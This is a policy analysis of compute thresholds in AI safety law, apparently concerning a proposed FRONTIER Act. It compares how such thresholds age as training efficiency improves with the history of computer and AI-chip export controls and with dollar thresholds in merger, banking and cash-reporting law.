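Effective compute combines the two trends. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base year:

effective compute = training compute × a^t

Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations in December 2026, and training efficiency then improves threefold a year. If the threshold hasn't changed by December 2028, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations will be exempt, even though it performs like one trained with about 9 × 10^26 operations using 2026 methods.

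If the regulator raises the threshold to 10^27 during those two years, the strongest exempt model will have 90 times the effective compute of the strongest model exempt at the start. To keep the exemption at its original capability level, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^25. The slower and faster rates below are the ends of Ho and colleagues' confidence interval.

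| Yearly efficiency factor | Effective compute exempt at 10^26 | Effective compute exempt at 10^27 | Threshold that preserves the original capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.2 times the original | 32 times | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 9 times | 90 times | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 5.3 | 28 times | 281 times | 3.6 × 10^24 |

Even at the slowest rate, the threshold would have to fall by more than two thirds to keep covering the same capabilities. The FRONTIER Act would not allow any of the reductions in the last column.

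At the middle rate, models just below 10^26 in late 2028 would be about as capable as today's leading models, if Sacks's figure is right. A threshold of 10^27 would exempt much more capable models. The regulator might go further and try to keep the threshold at a constant fraction of the compute used in the largest training run. If that compute grows fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^27 in two years, and the strongest exempt model would have 225 times the original effective compute.

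The compute needed for a given capability has plausibly fallen about threefold a year over the past few years. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and its March 2023 version scored 126.0 on the Epoch index. Two years later, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 131.1 with 2.3 × 10^24 operations, about a ninth as many, although the margins of error overlap. Moonshot AI says that Kimi K3's design and training methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as those of Kimi K2, which it released a year earlier. The far faster rate implied by comparing Kimi K2.5 with Grok 4 is unreliable, because Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

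### What raising the threshold would fix

The strongest reason to raise the threshold is the number of models it will cover. The Center for Data Innovation objects that a definition intended for a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred. In Epoch AI's median projection, only 11 notable models released in 2030 would be trained with more than a tenth of the compute used for that year's largest training run. Most of the covered models would therefore be well behind the leaders in compute.

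Epoch AI projects more than 100 models above 10^27 FLOP by 2030, so raising the threshold tenfold would remove only about half of the 235 models projected above 10^26 from regulation. It would remove a larger share in the next year or two, since models above 10^27 appear about a year later than those above 10^26.

A long list of covered models doesn't prove that a threshold covers harmless ones. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will usually be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2026. If the earlier model was dangerous enough to regulate, the later one probably is too, unless defenses have improved or experience has shown that the danger was exaggerated. A regulator can still use the number of covered models to estimate how much staff it needs.

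GPT-4.5 is a better example of over-inclusion. It is above the threshold, yet anyone can download stronger models that fall below it. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would correct this error by exempting GPT-4.5, but it would also exempt every new model that used up to ten times the old threshold's compute, however efficiently its developer had trained it.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* described the same dilemma in 2024. If legislators raise the threshold with the frontier, the law covers only the largest companies while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities. If they leave it at 10^26, the law eventually covers much of the industry. It concluded that governments should stop using compute to trigger regulation, except perhaps for basic reporting. That conclusion is persuasive for expensive duties such as licensing, but less so for the FRONTIER Act's lowest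 tier, which mainly requires reporting.

Lowering the threshold also has a drawback, which is that it covers many more models. At the middle rate, preserving the original capability level in late 2028 requires a threshold close to 10^25, and GovAI forecasts 103 to 306 foundation models above that level. After about six years, the equivalent threshold would be 10^23, and Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models above that level in 2025. A regulator can therefore keep lowering the threshold to track a dangerous capability for several years, but not indefinitely.

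### Whether it is enough to cover the largest developers

One can argue that this matters little as long as the most advanced developers remain above the threshold. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the *access effect*), and each developer gets better performance for the same money (the *performance effect*). The company that spends the most therefore stays ahead even as others reach its earlier results, and it will usually be the first to encounter a new danger.

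Suppose a large company uses 10^27 operations to train its best model, a smaller one uses 5 × 10^25, and training a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack currently takes 2 × 10^26. Only the large company can train such a model today. If training efficiency triples each year, the smaller company can do so after about 15 months. By then the large company's methods are also about four times as efficient, so it can train a still more capable model with the same 10^27 operations. The large company remains above the American threshold throughout, while the smaller company never reaches it. The regulator would have received the large company's reports and had 15 months to prepare.

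Good evidence suggests that the leading AI companies keep their advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the compute can catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). It concludes that distillation probably narrows the gap severalfold, but all three together probably do not close it. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A law that covers only the leaders would therefore probably give the government early warning of most new dangers.

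Early warning is less useful when a danger depends on an absolute level of capability, as with help in making a pathogen. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They also describe *performance ceilings*, levels beyond which a better model adds little practical value. Once a model can give reliable instructions for making a pathogen, a stronger model gives an attacker little more, and cheaper training mainly increases how many people can get such instructions.

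Some dangers may never require a large training run. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. They think such biological design tools could play an important part in developing biological weapons. The largest developers of general-purpose models would not necessarily be the first to discover such a danger.

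Defenders have better prospects against cyberattacks, since a leading company can use its stronger model to find and fix vulnerabilities before others can exploit them. But users take time to install the fixes. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, could cheaply turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. In this case the fixes themselves helped the attacker, and a stronger defending model would not have solved the problem unless it also got updates to users faster.

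Regulators may have little time to respond. Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, appeared in April 2026. scaling01 projected that the two fastest-improving Chinese developers would match its overall score around the end of December 2026, with a range from late October 2026 to April 2027. The projection relies on a score that scaling01 converted from Anthropic's own version of the index, and a model with the same overall score might be worse at finding vulnerabilities. Still, a lead of about nine months would be shorter than the 15 months that an ordinary rulemaking under the FRONTIER Act might take.

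Pilz and colleagues recommend using the period before a capability spreads to strengthen defenses, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and say governments may have to restrict the most dangerous capabilities. Their analysis supports giving the largest developers the heaviest duties, but not exempting everyone else once a dangerous capability becomes cheap to develop. They also assume at first that each developer can use only the models it trains, but when a company publishes its models' weights, as Moonshot AI does, other people get the capability without having to train a model.

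### How revenue and spending tests change who is left out

The money tests in American laws reduce the harm from covering too many models, since a start-up with little revenue would avoid the heavier duties even if cheaper chips let it exceed the compute threshold. The developers of many of the 235 models in Epoch AI's projection could therefore face only light duties, which weakens the case for raising the threshold to protect small companies.

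The tests will not exempt the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in a single quarter of 2026, almost enough to meet the FRONTIER Act's highest spending test, which covers three years.

But the tests don't reduce under-inclusion, because they apply only above the compute threshold. That matters most for well-funded developers with efficient methods. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a minority of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. A company could spend $1.5 billion on AI over three years and earn $200 million in revenue, enough to meet both money tests for a large developer, and still have no duties because its biggest training run took only 6 × 10^25 operations. At SB 1047's assumed price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, that run would cost $60 million, or 4% of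 the company's spending.

If Congress let the spending test apply without the compute threshold, the law would cover this company. It would still not cover a small company that downloaded an open model and spent little to train it for one dangerous task. A spending test could not cover that small company, but a lower compute threshold could if the law counted the compute used to train the original model as the company's own.

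## Export-control performance thresholds since the 1990s

In the 1990s, American companies needed a license to sell computers faster than a set speed to countries such as China or Russia. Presidents raised that speed nearly a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002 because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. Officials could no longer keep the slower machines out of other countries' hands, and they seldom examined whether those machines were still dangerous. Every change was an increase, but the reasons for the increases limit the support that advocates of raise-only thresholds might draw from this record.

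### How the rules measured a computer

In the 1990s, export controls rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP measures speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations. Exporters calculated CTP from a machine's design, without running a program. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, describes it as roughly equivalent to peak floating-point speed, adjusted for other kinds of arithmetic and for the length of the numbers a computer handles. In 1988, the Commerce Department proposed defining a supercomputer by the theoretical peak speed of one machine, the Cray-1. CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated exports to communist countries, adopted CTP in 1990.

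From 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, could buy any computer without a license. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan. Exports to tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, were essentially prohibited. In the table, the first two levels are general definitions of a supercomputer, and the rest are license thresholds for tier 3. Most of the MTOPS figures appear in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report. The last level comes from President Obama's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Regarding High-Performance Computer Export Controls*, which probably dates from 2011 or 2012, when the committee chairmen it names held office together.

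| Date | Level | Basis for the level |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Agreement with Japan, the other main producer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | New agreement with Japan; Washington had wanted 2,000 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers | The 1995 Stanford study |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers | Rapid technological change |
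| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers | Processors expected within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | Eight-processor computers expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | President Clinton favored ending the controls altogether |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 32-processor servers expected in early 2002 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new metric) | Chinese clusters of ordinary computers |
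| 2011 or 2012 | 3.0 weighted teraflops | Recommendation of four departments |

Between 1993 and 2002, the MTOPS threshold more than doubled every year on average. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1994 definition, nearly every new office computer would have counted as a supercomputer.

### The 1997 statute and the President's power to change its number

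Until 1997 the thresholds existed only in regulations, which the executive branch could revise by itself. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the 1996 revision in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). After that revision, exporters sent computers to China and Russia without licenses, and 17 of the computers illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

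In November 1997 Congress wrote a performance threshold into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998. Section 1211, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, required companies to notify the Commerce Department before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The departments concerned then had 10 days to respond, and if any of them objected in writing, the company needed a license. The Clinton administration warned that this "could create a bureaucratic logjam." The Wisconsin Project, which tracks weapons proliferation, pointed out in *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* that by the administration's own testimony the rule would affect an average of two computers a week.

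The statute allowed the President to raise or lower the threshold. Under subsection (d), the President "may establish a new composite theoretical performance level", and nothing in the section requires the new level to be higher or makes 2,000 a minimum. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe this as an authority to raise the level, which is how presidents used it, but the text is broader.

However, the drafters evidently expected the level to rise. Before any change, the President had to send Congress a report on whether other countries could supply computers between the old level and the new one, what military uses a computer at the new level could have, and how those uses would affect national security. These questions suit a proposal to release faster machines. A President who wanted to lower the level could have answered them too, but would still have had to wait, because the waiting period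 applied to every new level.

The waiting period was originally 180 days (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 106-596*), and Congress cut it to 60 days in October 2000. Changes to the notification level did not need congressional approval, but Congress received a report on them and could pass a law to stop them. The license level grew by an average of about half every six months from 1993 to 2002, so a new notification level could be out of date by the time it took effect. In August 2000, for example, President Clinton raised the license level to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but the notification level in the statute stayed at 12,500 until February 2001. During those six months, a company selling a 20,000-MTOPS computer to a buyer in India had to notify the government, even though such a sale did not normally need a license.

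Congress had also written the metric into the statute, and the metric proved harder to change than the number. In 2002 Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO that only new legislation could replace or eliminate MTOPS. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 provisions. The administration changed the metric anyway in 2006. It reported the new level to Congress under section 1211, although that section still referred to composite theoretical performance. McLoughlin and Fergusson had thought that changing the metric might need congressional approval. If a legislature lets a regulator revise the number but not the unit, the regulator can be left with an obsolete measure or a doubtful legal basis for a better one.

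### The lower bound of controllability

The study by Goodman and colleagues was the most systematic attempt to decide where to set an export threshold. They started from three conditions for export controls. The policy has a purpose only if some problems of great importance to national security require fast computers and hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems. For the policy to work, governments must also be able to control the computers effectively.

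From the third condition they derived a *lower bound of controllability*, a speed below which no reasonable effort could keep computers from spreading. They estimated it from how many units manufacturers had sold, how small the machines were, how many dealers sold them and how easily a buyer could add processors. An upper bound came from the least demanding important military use that needed more speed than this. A valid threshold had to satisfy:

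lower bound of controllability ≤ threshold ≤ speed needed for the next important military use

In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield uses, such as defense against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A threshold anywhere from 5,000 to 7,000 would have met both conditions. But they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, the government would have to give up controlling the first group of uses by 1997 and the second by 2000.

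Under this framework, the government drops a military use from the list once it cannot control the export of a computer powerful enough for that use. The use may be as dangerous as before, but export licensing no longer prevents it. Goodman and colleagues suspected that most national security applications had already reached that point or would by 2000. They recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year because, in their experience, the government put off reviews until industry pressure built up.

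The executive branch relied on the study when it set the 1996 levels. GAO's 1998 review found that the study had no empirical evidence for its conclusion that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study's criteria were also vague. For example, the number of units at which a model became hard to track could be anything from 200 to several thousand. GAO's inquiries suggested that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, because American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market and the other main producers had similar controls.

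Much of the uncontrollable supply was therefore American. The study assumed that a computer model became uncontrollable after about two years of open sales, because the first buyers would by then be replacing their machines and the manufacturer would lose track of the old ones. On that assumption, a government that raises its threshold helps to raise the lower bound, and can later cite the higher bound as a reason to raise the threshold again. Computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997, so officials also saw far fewer of the sales and knew less about where the machines were going.

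GAO also found that the government had not studied what countries of concern could do with the computers it released. The Energy Department completed such a study in June 1998, two and a half years after the change. It concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear weapons program most, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan had tested weapons that May, and the department thought the test data might let them make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. If so, better data had made a computer of a given speed more useful for weapons design, much as better training data lets an AI developer get more from a given amount of compute.

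### Clusters and the later increases

The speed limit applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could acquire a hundred computers below the threshold and connect them into a cluster, which works on one problem as a single system, with a speed far above it. According to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), users had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the license threshold was 28,000. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research center in India, a tier 3 country. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security."

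GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective and that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure even for a single machine. The formula depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not account for how quickly data moved between the processor, its memory and other processors. Experts whom the Defense Department convened in 1997 had found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. A 2001 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which McLoughlin and Fergusson quote, stated that "[n]either MTOPS nor any other parameter constitutes an adequate measure of system performance."

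But a cluster was not a full substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to operate, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 also found that clusters did not match a single fast machine. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) used this evidence to argue against the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, which it said would spare countries of concern from having to build inefficient clusters. The State Department replied that clustering had made control impossible. Each was partly right, because clusters did well on problems that divide into separate parts but badly on problems whose parts must constantly exchange data. A per-machine threshold could still delay work on problems that required constant data exchange, but it did little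 to delay work on the others.

GAO also complained that presidents did not carry out the analysis the 1997 law required. The August 2000 report to Congress mentioned only 22 of the 172 military applications that an earlier government-sponsored study had found running on computers up to the new level. It did not assess how any of the 22 would affect American security if China or Russia acquired the machines. The December 2001 report justified 190,000 MTOPS mainly with a forecast that 32-processor servers would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the report and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server by May. The forecast came from the computer industry, and Commerce officials said they lacked the resources for a formal study of foreign supply.

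Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the threshold on the market and on what it believed it could control, rather than on military applications. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs. In 2001, companies applied for 16 licenses for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and the government approved 15, so a lower threshold would have caused industry only a modest loss. The United States also acted without the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 33-country group that had replaced CoCom. Their threshold was still 28,000 MTOPS.

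The new metric of 2006, adjusted peak performance (APP), addressed some of the technical criticism. It counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which matter most in scientific work, and gives each processor a weight:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second)

The unit is the weighted teraflops (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, have a weight of 0.9, and all others 0.3. A vector supercomputer with a peak speed of one trillion operations per second therefore scores 0.9 WT, above the 2006 threshold of 0.75 WT, while a machine with twice that peak speed built from non-vector processors scores only 0.6 WT. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that CTP had rated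 cheap commercial systems as equal to specialized ones of greater military value, and had overstated the scientific capability of some by up to a factor of two.

APP was a better measure of what the government wanted to control, but the choice of threshold was no more transparent. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO reported that it could not determine why officials had picked 0.75 WT over the alternatives. Of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a license at that threshold. Defense officials said that assessing the security impact of every such computer would take too much time and money.

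By 2006, GAO had criticized the justifications for several increases, but each had still taken effect. The 1997 act required the President to send a report, but the new level could take effect even if the report's analysis was poor. A similar duty in an AI law could fail in the same way unless a court or a vote in Congress could stop a change that the regulator had not properly justified.

### How the AI chip rules changed direction

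The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the controls on AI chips. It authorizes limits on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026) treats commercial AI as dual-use. The act sets no performance threshold, so the Bureau of Industry and Security can tighten or relax chip thresholds by regulation, and it has done both.

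In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing power score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This second condition directly addressed the clustering of chips, because AI developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* observed that the thresholds matched Nvidia's A100 almost exactly. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second.

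Nvidia then produced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing power, but Nvidia had reduced the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second, so the rule did not cover it. A buyer could make up for much of the lost speed by dividing the work differently between chips.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection test and introduced another measure:

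performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimeters

The new rule covered any chip with total processing performance of 4,800 or more, and chips scoring as low as 1,600 if their performance density was at least 5.92. It placed some less dense chips in a second category with lighter restrictions. The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding the rule by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. Half an A100, for example, would score about 2,500, but its area would also be halved, so its density would still be about 6.

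| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Connection speed, gigabytes per second | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

For the densest chips, the change cut the processing threshold to a third of its former level. A regulator that could only raise the number in the 2022 rule could not have done this. The change did not close every gap, because Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the new limits, one of which was a processing threshold of 2,400. AI developers could similarly avoid a compute threshold by stopping a training run just short of it or by using distillation, and a regulator would need some power to respond.

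Companies dislike that power because the rules can change suddenly, as they did over the next three years. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. By August the government had agreed to issue licenses. In January 2026 the bureau relaxed its policy on much stronger chips. It had presumed that it would refuse licenses for them, but would now consider applications case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and stayed under a limit on memory speed. These included Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800.

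A manufacturer that plans a chip years in advance can reasonably object to reversals like these. The reversals are the best evidence in the history of export controls for limiting a regulator's discretion. But the relaxations were as abrupt as the restrictions, so a ban on tightening alone would remove only one source of uncertainty. A fixed notice period, like the one in the 1997 act, would apply to changes in either direction.

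### The short-lived control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department extended export controls from chips to AI models. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have required companies to get a license to send the weights of some advanced models to most countries. The control applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same threshold the 2023 executive order had used. It exempted models whose weights the developer had published and closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model.

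The second exemption applied the reasoning of Goodman and colleagues to software. Once anyone can download a model of a given strength, requiring a license for a weaker closed model does not deny foreign buyers any capability. The best open-weight model so served as a lower bound of controllability, and the threshold for control would have risen without new regulation as open models improved.

The exemption's effect would have depended on how regulators measured a model's power. It would probably have made little difference if they used training compute, because the leading open models appear to be far below 10^26 operations. If they used benchmark scores, some very large closed models, such as Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, would by now be exempt because they appear to score below the open model Kimi K3. A regulator must therefore still choose the measure for an automatic adjustment, and that choice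 can determine whether the adjustment has any effect.

The control never operated in practice. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the framework, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it. Officials said it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. They objected mainly to its worldwide system of chip quotas, so the rescission is not evidence that the control on weights was unworkable.

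### Where the comparison with AI safety thresholds fails

An export control works by denying access. If a Chinese laboratory can buy a 7,000-MTOPS computer from a local dealer, refusing it an American one achieves almost nothing and costs an American company the sale. Raising the threshold to 7,000 MTOPS then gives up very little security, however dangerous the computer's uses may be. The policy also aimed to give American forces better computing than their opponents, and the United States could keep that lead while both sides' computers improved.

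An AI safety law requires a developer to test its own model, report on it and reduce its dangers. Those duties still serve their purpose when another company releases an equally capable model. If ten companies can each train a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen, the public is in more danger than if only one could, and the law has more reason to cover all ten. Applying the export rule here would exempt models from safety tests because dangerous models had become common.

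A defender of higher thresholds could answer that availability also matters for safety. If anyone can already download a model with a certain dangerous ability, releasing another with the same ability adds little risk, and testing it may be a waste of effort. This is a fair argument for lighter duties on models no more capable than those people can already download, but applying it requires comparing abilities, which a compute threshold does not do. The argument is also weaker for a closed model, because its developer can still control how people use it.

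Time also affects the two kinds of threshold differently. A 2,000-MTOPS computer was as fast in 2006 as in 1996, so a fixed export limit continued to cover machines of the same speed, and it covered more machines as computers improved. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year, but the models it exempts become more capable as training methods improve. AI regulators face this problem constantly, while export officials faced a comparable one only occasionally, as when nuclear tests made slower computers more useful to India and Pakistan.

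## Dollar thresholds in merger, banking and anti-money-laundering law

Inflation changes what a dollar threshold covers, much as better algorithms change what a compute threshold covers. Merger law corrects for this every year by formula, while the main anti-money-laundering threshold has stayed at $10,000 for more than half a century. Banking law also has a raise-only clause. Appliance-efficiency law works in the opposite direction by stopping the regulator from weakening a standard.

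### Merger notification and an index that moves both ways

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait before completing it. The rule is in section 7A of the Clayton Act (15 U.S.C. 18a). In 2000, Congress set the lowest size limit at $50 million and made it an *indexed limit*, which moves automatically with a published statistic. The statistic is gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's residents produce in a year:

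limit = $50 million × (GNP in the latest fiscal year ÷ GNP in the year to September 2003)

The 2026 threshold is $133.9 million (Federal Trade Commission, *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act*), up from $126.4 million (law firm Foley, *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment*, 2026). Nominal GNP had therefore grown to about 2.7 times its 2003 level.

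The limit has also fallen twice, both times after a recession, from $65.2 million to $63.4 million in 2010 and from $94 million to $92 million in 2021. A company that bought $93 million of another company's shares in late 2020 did not have to notify the government, but the same purchase a year later could have required a notice. The FTC calculated and published the lower limits without having to decide that the law should cover smaller deals.

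One of the main worries about letting a regulator lower a threshold is that it might do so repeatedly to extend its reach. This arrangement prevents that, because the FTC chooses neither the formula nor the statistic, which comes from the Commerce Department. Companies can also predict next year's threshold fairly well from economic news.

But indexing the limit to GNP only preserves the choice Congress made in 2000. GNP measures the size of the economy, not the harm a merger of a given size does to competition. If economists found that many harmful mergers fell below the limit, the formula would still adjust it only for changes in GNP.

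The same law also contains a raise-only index. Merging companies pay a filing fee, and Congress tied the fee amounts to "the percentage increase, if any" in consumer prices since the year to September 2022. In effect:

fee = original fee × (consumer prices now ÷ consumer prices in 2022), but never less than the original fee

Because the comparison is always with 2022, falling prices could undo part of an earlier increase but could not take the fee below the amount in the statute. This fixed floor is the weaker form of raise-only clause. It does little harm here, because consumer prices rarely fall for long and a fee that is slightly too high does not exempt anyone from the law.

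### The $10,000 cash-reporting limit

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. The statute (31 U.S.C. 5313) lets the Secretary of the Treasury set the amount, and a Treasury regulation (31 CFR 1010.311) sets it for banks. The Treasury could have raised or lowered the threshold at any time but has kept it at $10,000 since the early 1970s.

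In today's money, the original limit would be about $80,000. *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (McGuireWoods, 2025) gives a similar figure for the change between 1970 and 2025, although it swaps the two years. A transaction at the limit today would have been worth about $1,250 in 1970. Financial institutions filed about 20.8 million of these reports in fiscal 2023, roughly 60% more than in 2002. Inflation is only one reason for the growth, since the population and the economy grew too.

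Several proposals would now raise the limit:

- The STREAMLINE Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, would raise it to $30,000 and require the Treasury to adjust it for inflation every five years, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). It would also raise some limits for reporting suspicious activity, for example from $5,000 to $10,000.
- A House committee approved a similar bill, U.S. Congress' *H. R. 1799* (2026), and sent it to the full House in March 2026. A summary of the bill, PolicyRisk's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, says that the increase to $30,000 would come within 180 days, and that the later adjustments would follow consumer prices, rounded to the nearest $500.
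- The Treasury may act by itself. In July 2026, lawmakers of both parties pressed Andrea Gacki, who directs the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), to raise the limit. Gacki replied that senior Treasury officials might take steps to do so, according to Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*.

A month earlier, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) had written to Gacki that it was "deeply disappointed" FinCEN's latest proposed rule did not change the limits. Even an increase to $30,000 would restore less than half of the original value.

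The cash limit shows that a regulator with the power to raise or lower a threshold may leave it unchanged for decades if nothing obliges the regulator to reconsider it. The European Commission has also left its compute threshold unchanged so far, though only for two years. Requiring the regulator to review the threshold, or indexing it, addresses this problem better than only giving the regulator power to move it in either direction.

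Bank customers also adjust their behavior to a limit they know about. Splitting a deposit into smaller ones to avoid a report is a crime, and banks watch for it. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, criticized the Bank Secrecy Act in congressional testimony in May 2026. He mentioned transactions below $10,000 among the things that lead banks to report a customer as suspicious (Anthony 2026). A customer who stays under the limit can therefore draw attention, unlike an AI developer that stops a training run just below 10^26 operations.

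### Why inflation and efficiency pull in opposite directions

Inflation makes a fixed dollar threshold cover more than the legislature intended. A $10,000 transaction was large in 1970 but is much less so now, so banks report many ordinary transactions. Raising the threshold corrects this over-inclusion.

As algorithms become more efficient, a fixed compute limit covers less than the legislature intended. To keep the original meaning of each limit, a regulator would have to multiply the dollar limit by the growth in prices and divide the compute limit by the growth in efficiency.

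Inflation is also much slower than the improvement in AI efficiency. American consumer prices took about 55 years to rise eightfold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to an eighth in less than two years. A compute limit can therefore become obsolete during a delay that would hardly matter for a dollar limit.

A raise-only clause is therefore reasonable for dollar amounts, and legislators who are used to inflation may use one out of habit. The FRONTIER Act applies the same rule to its revenue and spending tests, where it mostly makes sense, and to its count of operations, which inflation does not affect. Inflation and the growth of training runs both push more cases over a fixed limit. But inflation has made a $10,000 deposit matter less than it did in 1970, while better methods make a training run of 10^26 operations produce a more capable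 model.

### The raise-only clause in bank supervision

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to write stricter rules for large banks. Under section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act (12 U.S.C. 5365), the rules applied to bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, with at least $50 billion in assets.

The section, as it stood in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies* (2017), contained a raise-only clause that let the Fed "establish an asset threshold above $50,000,000,000" for some of the standards. These included plans for winding up a failed bank, limits on exposure to any one company, and limits on short-term debt. Better Markets (2015), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, distinguished these from standards that the Fed could adjust but had to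 apply to every bank above $50 billion, such as capital and liquidity requirements and yearly stress tests. The clause was therefore narrower than the FRONTIER Act's, under which raising the compute threshold would remove every duty at once.

The Fed also needed a recommendation from the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators, before it could use this power. The U.S. Code restricts the council in the same way, allowing it to recommend only a threshold "higher than the applicable threshold". The FRONTIER Act's two-year review is similarly limited to whether an increase is warranted.

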